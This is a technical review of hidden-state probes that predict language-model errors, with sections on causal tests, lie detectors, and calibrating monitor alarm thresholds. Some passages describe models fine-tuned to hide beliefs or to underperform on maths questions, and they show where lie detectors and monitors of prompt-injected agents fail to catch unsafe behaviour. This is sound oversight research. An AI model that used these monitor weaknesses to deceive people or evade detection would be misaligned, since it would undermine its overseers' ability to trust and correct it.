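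For the 4B model, a probe trained directly on the labelled steps came within two steps of the right one in 46.3% of 2,289 test traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe failed to beat the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five of these probes produced a lead of 2.6 percentage points with one way of weighting the training data, but no clear lead with the other. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was trained to predict rollout success rates. It came within two steps in 42.9% of traces, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

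The hidden states may still contain better information about the faulty step. The labels are noisy. If the model's true chance of success at some point is 20%, all eight rollouts will still fail about one time in six. An alignment error also made the probes read each step too early. In about half of the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The same error affected the probes that predict the final result, so their scores may also be too low.

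In a smaller collection, a search using rollouts located the step to within two steps in 80.4% of the 4B model's lost traces, after testing an average of 6.6 points per trace. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the same rollouts had supplied the labels. With four to eight rollouts at each point, the search would take roughly 26 to 53 continuations per trace.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

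The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* detected planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly but were close to chance at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. The researchers generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They then made 900 corrupted versions by planting a wrong result in one of the earlier steps, such as one that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. For the main test, they paired clean and corrupted versions that differed only in the result of the first step.

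They trained linear probes on four small Qwen and Llama models to tell the two versions apart, testing one model both with and without its reasoning mode. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.994. A probe trained on four of the five types of planted error and tested on the fifth still scored above 0.91 every time, so it hadn't just learned what each type looks like.

The researchers then used the same probes to predict which planted errors would cause the model to fail. The AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53.

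This is weaker evidence against using probes to predict failure than it may seem, because these probes had learned only to separate clean from corrupted problems. All corrupted problems had the same label, so the training never rewarded a probe for distinguishing harmful errors from harmless ones. A probe trained on the final outcome might do better.

The definition of failure was also narrow. A planted error counted as causing a failure only if the model solved the clean version and got the corrupted one wrong. If it got both wrong, the case counted as a non-failure, even though an overseer would want to catch that wrong answer too.

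Finally, the test was small. Each standard model answered 86 problems in each of three conditions, for a total of 258 answers. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so at most about 27 planted errors per model could have caused a failure. With so few cases, each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.07. The results rule out an AUROC for predicting failure close to the 0.98 for detection, but the test could have missed a modest ability to predict failure in any one model.

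### Confidence that follows consistency

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. Before answering each multiple-choice question, ten open models estimated how likely they were to get it right. The researchers trained adapters that changed the models, along with a linear readout, so the experiment tests trained self-report rather than probes on an unchanged model.

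The researchers compared each estimate with two properties of the model's answer. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

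Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. But the estimates tracked different things depending on how close the questions were to the training data. The table shows correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
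| Medicine, on topics left out of training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model strongly overestimated its accuracy when it consistently chose a wrong option. Its estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even when its true accuracy was close to zero. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine.

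When the linear readout used the middle of the network instead of the end, the estimates still tracked consistency, but on arithmetic their closer link to accuracy largely disappeared. During training, the models learned to track consistency first and their accuracy on particular questions later. On science and medicine, what they learned about their accuracy didn't carry over to new topics.

This means that training a model on correctness doesn't guarantee a correctness signal on unfamiliar questions. The model may instead learn to report how confident it is in its answer, and its most confident errors would then look the safest. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has this weakness by design, but here it appeared even though the training target was accuracy.

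The problem is milder for probes on unchanged models. Tan and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on hidden states from trivia or science questions, then tested them on both datasets. Switching to the other dataset lowered the average AUROC across four models by about 0.06 on errors the model repeated in every sample, but by only 0.02 on errors that varied. The average on repeated errors was still about 0.75 on the other dataset, so these probes were detecting more than consistency.

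A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated an error in every sample on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions, a probe on its own hidden states scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's scored 0.874, and the two combined scored 0.879.

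Much of this gain may come from the larger model answering more of the questions correctly. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states. Second models with only 3 billion parameters improved the score by 0.01 to 0.02. An overseer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model on every answer should also try having it answer the questions and checking where its answers differ from the original model's.

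## Testing whether the probe reads a state the model uses

A probe can predict errors well without showing how the model makes them. A high AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that a probe reveals what the model "knows", or that pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction would make an answer more truthful. Both are claims about how the model computes its output, and they need further tests.

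### Present, decodable and used

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) separates three properties for an audit of drone-video classifiers. For a hidden state h and a fact M, such as whether the answer is wrong, the definitions are roughly as follows.

- The hidden state encodes M if the mutual information I(h; M) is above zero.
- A family of probes can decode M if some probe in the family predicts it with an error below a chosen tolerance.
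- The model uses M if setting M to different values changes its output: P(output | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m₂)). Here "do" means that the experimenter sets M instead of just observing it.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the answer is wrong exactly when they differ. A linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights, because no weighted sum of a and b tends to be higher for wrong answers. A small neural network could multiply the two numbers and classify every case correctly.

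Suppose the model also represents a third number, c, which is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones. A linear probe that reads c can separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 1.0. But if the model's later layers give c no weight, changing c will change the probe's score but not the answer. Those layers might use the product of a and b to determine whether the model hedges, so a linear probe that fails on a and b doesn't show that the model ignores them.

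### Steering, removal and their controls

Experimenters can't directly set whether an answer is wrong, so they change the hidden state instead. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's direction and let the model continue:

h′ = h + αv, where v = w/‖w‖.

Adding α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ to the model's activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's score before the sigmoid by α‖w‖. If the model hedges or declines more often as α grows, shifting the activation in this direction is sufficient to influence that behaviour.

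Removal, also called ablation, deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Removing the component of the activation h along the probe's direction w leaves an activation h′ with w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives every answer the same score. If the behaviour being tested then weakens, the model relied on that direction, but if it persists, the model can produce it without that direction.

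*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a gentler intervention. It swaps one number, the hidden state's value along a single direction, between a prompt that asks whether A causes B and one that asks whether B causes A, then checks whether the yes-or-no answer flips. The model produced the swapped value itself, so the swap is less likely to create a hidden state unlike any the model normally computes.

Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a model, so the experimenter also needs to steer along random directions with the same α. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.017 with the probe's direction. Removal is harder to control for, because hidden states may extend much further along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing more of a hidden state does more damage, whatever the removed part represents. A fair control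 therefore changes the hidden state by the same amount as removing the probe's direction does.

Steering at other layers is also a useful control. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe on the full hidden state worked equally well at every layer, but intervening along an axis between image and text representations had its largest effect at layer 5.

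A null result can also come from a weak test. The probe in *The Truth Was Never Gone* recovered the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction had no orderly effect at small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state. The model never answered truthfully in those trials before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

The probe's direction may also work poorly for steering, as *ChainSearch* (2026) points out for probes that predict correctness. Training fits the probe's weights to separate the classes, which includes cancelling unrelated variation. The best direction for reading a signal can therefore differ from the direction in which the model's layers write it.

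An auditor can sort the outcome of these tests into six verdicts.

| Verdict | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Not decodable | The probe doesn't beat chance |
| Explained by surface cues | The probe beats chance, but a simple text baseline does as well |
| Ineffective intervention | Steering never moved the model's internal state, so it tested nothing |
| Not causally sufficient | Steering changes behaviour no more than the matched controls do |
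| Causally sufficient | Steering beats every control, and stronger steering has a larger effect |
| Insufficient protocol | The experiment lacks a test or control needed for any other verdict |

The removal test has its own verdict, which is "necessary" if removing the probe's direction weakens the behaviour more than removing a random direction does, and "not necessary" if it doesn't. Most of the uncertainty probes described so far would be classed as "insufficient protocol", because the experiments measured only prediction. That verdict means the evidence is missing and does not count against the probe.

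### Directions that detect errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained linear probes to detect the wrong answers. They then steered the models along the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. They applied the steering at the probe's best layer, just before the model's first output token, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

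This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pushing a model's hidden state towards "right" can't make it produce a fact it never learned, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models became more hesitant. The probes also performed only modestly, with best AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with random directions.

The exact zero is suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that it held even when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. The steering may have damaged the text, or the steering or scoring may be faulty. They accept that they can't tell whether the model doesn't use the direction or they chose the intervention badly.

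*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also counted the correct answers that steering made wrong. On medical questions, its correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out reasoning traces, 0.186 above the best uncertainty baseline. On 1,273 test questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.610 and its lead was 0.041. Steering every answer by a fixed amount lowered accuracy. Steering only when the probe flagged a likely error raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on 300 questions. It corrected 45 answers and made 37 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

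A probe's direction can mix signals that the model uses with signals it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The study ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's behaviour responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

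Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The text stayed coherent throughout, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference. A developer who looked only at the probe's weights couldn't have known which features the model relied on.

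### The right value in the hidden state, the wrong one in the answer

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contain the answer. Each prompt assigns a word such as "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with 256 tokens of filler after each. The model must then give the word assigned to the first name. With about 50 possible words, a guess is right about 2% of the time.

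Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.0% of these questions correctly. On the trials where it gave a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state identified the right word 73.9% of the time. The model computes its output from that same hidden state, so the probe and the model produced different answers from the same vector. At a middle layer, the probe was right only 8.3% of the time.

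Karim and colleagues describe the gap as available information, I(V; H), against used information, I(V; Y). V is the right word, H the hidden state and Y the model's choice. If M words are equally likely and the error rate is ε, Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the used information:

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The model's highest-ranked word from the list was right 25.5% of the time, which gives about 0.45 nats. The same formula gives about 2.32 nats for the probe's 73.9%, out of a possible 3.91. The second figure is only a guide, because the probe saw a selected set of trials. "Used" also has a weaker meaning here than in Su and Zhang's definition, since it measures what the output reveals about V and involves no intervention.

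The researchers intervened in a separate test by copying activations from runs with right answers into runs with wrong ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, pushed the model towards the wrong one.

The information also became harder to read over longer distances. With 512 filler tokens, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, where the model had to give the first of several words assigned to the same name, the probe's accuracy was 35.4% at 256 tokens and 12.4% at 512.

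An overseer couldn't simply copy this probe, because Karim and colleagues trained it only on trials where the model was wrong. It could therefore learn to discount whichever word the model favoured, which would turn some right answers into wrong ones if the probe were used on a mixture of both.

### Truth probes under a persona

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also rated the false statements as more true, so they would have misled an overseer who relied on them to catch falsehoods.

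Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the model's answer by changing the truth signal. Removing the truth directions shrank the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised agreement with false statements from 5% to 60%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave agreement at about 53%.

A second probe, at the position where the model writes its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A signal can therefore track the output closely while contributing little to it.

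The experiment doesn't rule out that truth plays a part in the answers, because a model may store the same information along several directions, so that removing one leaves the others intact. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

Other interventions do change behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence trials. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

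This direction was derived from the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. It may therefore contain the decision to abstain as well as the uncertainty that leads to it, and steering along it could change the decision directly. The result still shows that a direction related to confidence can have a large and orderly effect on a model's behavior.

### Doubt written into the text

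An overseer can also influence a model through its text, without editing its hidden states directly. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models solve maths problems and state their confidence after every step. A stronger model, given reference solutions, located the first mistake in each of 2,017 attempts.

The models' average stated confidence in that step was still 95.3% to 99.9%. Stated confidence was almost no use for finding the error, since among steps at the same position it separated sound reasoning from faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561.

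Theron then cut the attempts off at the mistake, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the models continue. The 10% figure led to more corrected answers in all four models. But when it followed a sound step, the models more often abandoned valid reasoning.

| Model | Gain after a faulty step (points) | Loss after a sound step (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
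| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |

The last column is loss / (gain + loss), the share of flagged steps that must be faulty for the intervention to help on balance. When the prompt also told the models to recheck their work if confidence fell below 50%, 38.0% of Qwen's faulty attempts ended correctly, compared with 23.0% with the high figure. For Llama, the same instruction raised the loss on sound steps to 22.8 points.

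These models could respond to doubt but didn't express it at the right moment. A probe might supply the missing warning, even if it read a signal that the model doesn't use. But Theron used reference solutions to place the markers, and a probe would have to find the faulty step without them. Subhnil and colleagues' probes barely matched a rule that always picked the same relative position.

### Can a probe show what a model believes?

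An auditor might report that a model gave an answer it believed to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether lie detectors can support such claims. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By that definition, a model trained to call the sky green isn't lying if training changed its belief or only taught it a reflex.

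In the first set of tests, the researchers prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to be honest or to lie about trivia the models could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

For the second set, the researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman or the fact that they underperformed on maths questions in English. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked some of the beliefs indirectly, for instance with French translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Versions of the newer Qwen model assumed the trained gender in 78% of such tests, and versions of the older one did so in 60%.

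The table gives median results for three of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
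| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's performance fell partly because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary assistant responses. The probe still ranked lies above honest statements fairly well, but the threshold no longer separated them. The probe also did badly when the researchers prompted models that had not been fine-tuned to keep the gender secret, so the type of lie was evidently a problem in itself. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of that probe's fall.

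The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other evidence, from a strong hope, that they can support claims about a model's beliefs with around 95% confidence. If half of a set of statements are lies and a detector is equally accurate on lies and honest statements, then at a balanced accuracy of 0.65, 35% of the statements it labels honest would be lies. The best probe or probability-based detector on one large model, GLM 5.1, reached 0.91, which would reduce that share to 9% under the same assumptions.

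They conclude that the strong hope is far from achievable and the weak one is plausible. Better detectors alone wouldn't resolve the question, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can include only lies that the researchers could expose some other way.

### When an alarm needs causal evidence

An overseer who only wants to choose answers for review doesn't need to show that the model uses the state the probe reads. The reviewer acts on the probe's output, so a reliable correlation is enough. For example, observer models detect unsupported claims in text that other models wrote, so their hidden states can't have caused those errors. The medical probe ranked answers better than the uncertainty baselines did, even though steering produced no clear net gain in accuracy.

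Causal testing helps show whether a probe could fail unnoticed after the model is updated. If later layers don't use the signal that the probe reads, further training can alter or erase it without making the answers any worse, and the probe could then fail with no outward sign. Such a failure is easier to notice when the model relies on the signal to hedge or decline, because those behaviours would probably change too.

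These experiments don't test the argument, though it is plausible. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so their results don't show how well an existing probe works after its model changes. To test this directly, researchers could take several probes with similar AUROCs, measure how much the model's behaviour depends on each probe's direction, fine-tune the model and test the probes again. If the probes that read signals the model uses lost clearly less accuracy, causal tests would be worth running even for a simple alarm. Until someone shows this, an overseer gets more direct evidence by retesting the probe after each update.

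Other claims can't do without an intervention.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Answers with high scores are often wrong | Labelled answers like those in use; no causal test |
| The model relies on this signal when it hedges or declines | Steering and removal, with matched controls |
| Steering along this direction improves answers | Steering tests that count corrected and spoiled answers |
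| The model believes its answer is false | Independent evidence of the belief, and causal tests if the claim is that the belief drives the answer |

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* showed with planted arithmetic errors that detecting an error is no substitute for the evidence in the lower rows. A developer who has only an AUROC can write that a probe predicted the error from the hidden state, but not that the model knew it was wrong.

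## Turning the score into an alarm

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks pairs of answers, but an overseer has to decide what to do with each answer as it arrives. The overseer therefore sets a threshold. Answers that score above it set off an alarm, and the rest pass. Two probes with the same AUROC can catch different shares of errors at the chosen threshold. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, although the overseer's workload does.

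### What one threshold does to a day's answers

Suppose the assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 1,000 of them wrong, has an alarm that catches 40% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.84 to do this. The alarm flags 400 wrong answers and 450 right ones (5% of 9,000), so 47% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 9,150 answers it doesn't flag, 600 (6.6%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

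The share of flags that are right is called precision. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of errors caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

The table applies the same alarm to assistants with different error rates.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
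| 30% | 1,200 | 350 | 77% | 21.3% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 47% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 80 | 490 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7% | 0.6% |

If a better model cut the error rate from 10% to 1%, reviewers would get 535 flags a day instead of 850 but find only 40 errors instead of 400. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers hides this problem, because the same alarm would have 89% precision on it.

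*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) does this calculation for tools that detect fabricated references in scientific papers. Most of the tools are language models rather than probes, but the arithmetic is the same. At a realistic rate of 2% fabricated references, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independently developed tools, about 16%. It caught 47.6% of fabrications and flagged 5.0% of valid references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of fabrications but also flagged 70.2% of valid references, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

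The ratio c/f determines which tool has the higher precision, whatever the error rate, but not which tool is more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a precision of only about 10%, but it missed 8% of the fabrications, while Gemini missed more than half.

Precision also depends on how closely the cases that should not raise an alarm resemble those that should. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. For an uncertainty probe, the equivalent of those harder cases would be correct answers to hard questions. A developer who measures the false-alarm rate mostly on easy questions will probably underestimate it.

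### Choosing where to set it

One way to choose a threshold is to review an answer only when doing so saves time on average. If a review always finds the error, this happens when the answer's chance of being wrong exceeds the time a review takes divided by the time lost to a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to AI reviewers that check AI-written drafts. A lookup takes 3 minutes, nine lookups cover a whole draft, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

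At those prices, the threshold in the running case is too high. The unflagged answers are wrong 6.6% of the time, so on average they are worth checking too, though they wouldn't be for an assistant with a 2% error rate. An overseer can apply the rule to individual answers only if the probe is well calibrated, because the rule compares a probability with a cost ratio.

Reviewers' time is often the limiting factor. A team that can check 300 answers a day would have to raise the threshold until the alarm flags only 300. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 190 of those would be errors, a precision of 64%, but the other 810 errors each day would go unreviewed.

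### One task, many chances to alarm

So far each answer has counted separately. Suppose instead that the assistant writes reports with ten sections, and an alarm on any section sends the whole report to a reviewer. A sound report then has ten chances to set off a false alarm. If the chances are independent and each is 5%, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401.

If alarms in different sections were independent, the rate per report would be 22.6% with five sections and 64.2% with twenty. Gao points out that they may not be, so the rate per section doesn't determine the rate per report. With ten sections, the rate per report is 5% if the same reports set off the alarm in every section, and 50% if no report sets it off twice.

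A developer can score each sound report by its highest section score and set the threshold from those scores rather than guessing. This makes the alarm much less sensitive. If a report has ten independent sections, a false-alarm rate of 5% per report requires a rate of about 0.5% per section. The probe that caught 40% of individual errors would then catch about 12%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues calibrated an alarm this way on whole outputs in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). A separate model scored the soundness of a maths solution after each step, and the alarm went off the first time the score fell below a threshold. They tested it on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 90% of the time, and Mistral-7B, which was right 26% of the time. The false-alarm rate per solution stayed within the chosen limit for both models. When the alarm caught a wrong solution, it typically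 did so about halfway through.

Calibration controls the false-alarm rate, but how many errors the alarm catches depends on the signal. At a false-alarm rate of about 30% on Mistral's solutions, the separate model's estimates caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. The lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no computation, caught about half. Schirmer and colleagues didn't test a hidden-state probe.

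### How many sound cases a guarantee takes

A developer can measure the false-alarm rate only on a sample, and the true rate may be higher. Suppose the developer collects m sound tasks that played no part in training and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Some score t exists that exactly 5% of all sound tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if every task in the sample scores below t, and the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

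0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The developer therefore needs at least 59 sound tasks. For a false-alarm rate of α and a confidence of 1 − δ, the minimum is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. The formula appears in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives a medical example that required 59 patients with a rare cancer, but the dataset had 31. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates the minimum for factory inspection as 29 for a 10% rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

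A threshold set from the minimum sample of 59 sound tasks will usually be stricter than necessary. On average, one new sound task in 60 would score higher than all 59, which is a false-alarm rate of 1.7% when 5% is permitted. At such a threshold, the probe in the running case would catch about 20% of errors, half of what it catches at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 372 sound tasks, the developer could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score under the same guarantee and catch about 32% of errors.

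Schirmer and colleagues also tested a weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. For a 5% limit, 19 sound tasks are enough, because a new one has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring higher than all of them. But a developer has only one sample, and with 19 tasks there is a 38% chance that the resulting threshold gives a false-alarm rate above 5%.

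A developer may prefer to guarantee that the alarm misses at most 5% of errors. This requires at least 59 wrong answers, and finding that many in the running example would mean labelling about 590 of the assistant's answers. The developer then has to accept the resulting false-alarm rate. To catch 95% of errors in this example, the probe would have to flag about 60% of the right answers.

All of these guarantees assume that the sample consists of independent tasks like those the model handles in use, so ten attempts at the same task count as one task.

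### Gao's audit of four alarms

Gao asked what evidence a developer needs before calling a probe's score an alarm, and proposed an eight-part contract for the developer to fill in before testing. The last column of the table shows the contract filled in for the assistant in the running example.

| Part | What it settles | For the running assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the alarm predicts | The answer is wrong |
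| Observability | What a monitor without hidden states could see at that moment | Question, answer and token probabilities |
| Identity | What must stay within one data split | A question and all its answers |
| Timing | When the probe takes its reading | After the answer, before the user gets it |
| Unit | What one alarm makes someone check | One answer |
| Comparator | What the probe has to beat | A classifier trained on everything observable |
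| Calibration | Which data and rule set the threshold | At least 59 new right answers for a 5% rate |
| Cost | What monitoring, reviews and mistaken interventions cost | Reviewers' time and delays to right answers |

The contract leads to three levels of claim. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires the probe to rank held-out cases better than chance. The next, "restricted predictive value", requires a clear gain over a strong monitor that doesn't use hidden states. The highest, "alarm-policy validity", also requires a threshold fixed in advance, a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit on the test data, enough positive cases to test on and a statement of costs. These levels correspond roughly to recoverable, additional and usable. Even the highest level doesn't establish that acting on the alarm improves anything.

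Gao then audited monitors in four settings. In the first, the monitors predict whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation, and in the second, whether a model will refuse a request. The other two settings involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one, the monitors predict whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and in the other, whether an agent will fail at a task in a customer-management program. The table shows results for monitors that combine hidden states with observable information.

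| Target | Sound cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% setting: caught / false alarms | 10% setting: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Obeying a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| Task failure | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of these monitors predicts whether an answer is wrong. The closest target is task failure, for which Gao couldn't set a threshold. Developers of uncertainty probes can use the same method, but they can't assume their probes will match these numbers.

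The most striking failure came with the planted instructions, where the agent attempted each case ten times. Another monitor, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This is probably partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to be high enough for the most suspect of up to ten safe attempts. A monitor without hidden states caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting with ten attempts per case, and 5 of 14 with one attempt per case and a new threshold.

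At the 10% setting, the false-alarm rate was nearly twice what Gao had planned. The main hidden-state monitor flagged 14 of the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao used more calibration cases (100) than the formula requires, but the guarantee doesn't cover tasks that differ from the calibration cases. Gao had also decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases. There were only 38, so Gao classified the evidence as insufficient.

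An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on some kinds of cases. At the 5% setting, the monitor without hidden states raised false alarms on 2.7% of cases overall but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack.

In the task-failure setting, the lowest false-alarm rate that 23 independent sound cases can certify is 12.2%. Gao's rule therefore set an infinite threshold. The monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works well.

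Gao also found a case where choosing a probe by its AUROC would have picked the worse alarm. Training the refusal monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting cut the share caught from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying both.

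No monitor reached the highest level, partly because Gao required each to catch at least 80% of positive cases at both settings. Many overseers would accept a lower share. At its 5% setting, the refusal monitor would produce 719 true flags and 219 false alarms a day for the assistant in the running example, far better than that example's alarm. In the first two settings, hidden states also raised the share of positive cases caught at the 5% setting, by 26 and 11 percentage points. Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews or of mistaken interventions.

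### Review, abstention and search

The right threshold depends on what happens to the flagged answers. An overseer can pass them to a larger model, send them to a person, withhold them or have the system look for evidence.

Human review helps only if the reviewer recognises the error. If reviewers spot 70% of the errors they read, the 400 true flags in the running case lead to 280 corrections. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. Reviewers might do better if they wrote down their own answer before seeing the model's.

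More detailed warnings don't necessarily help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

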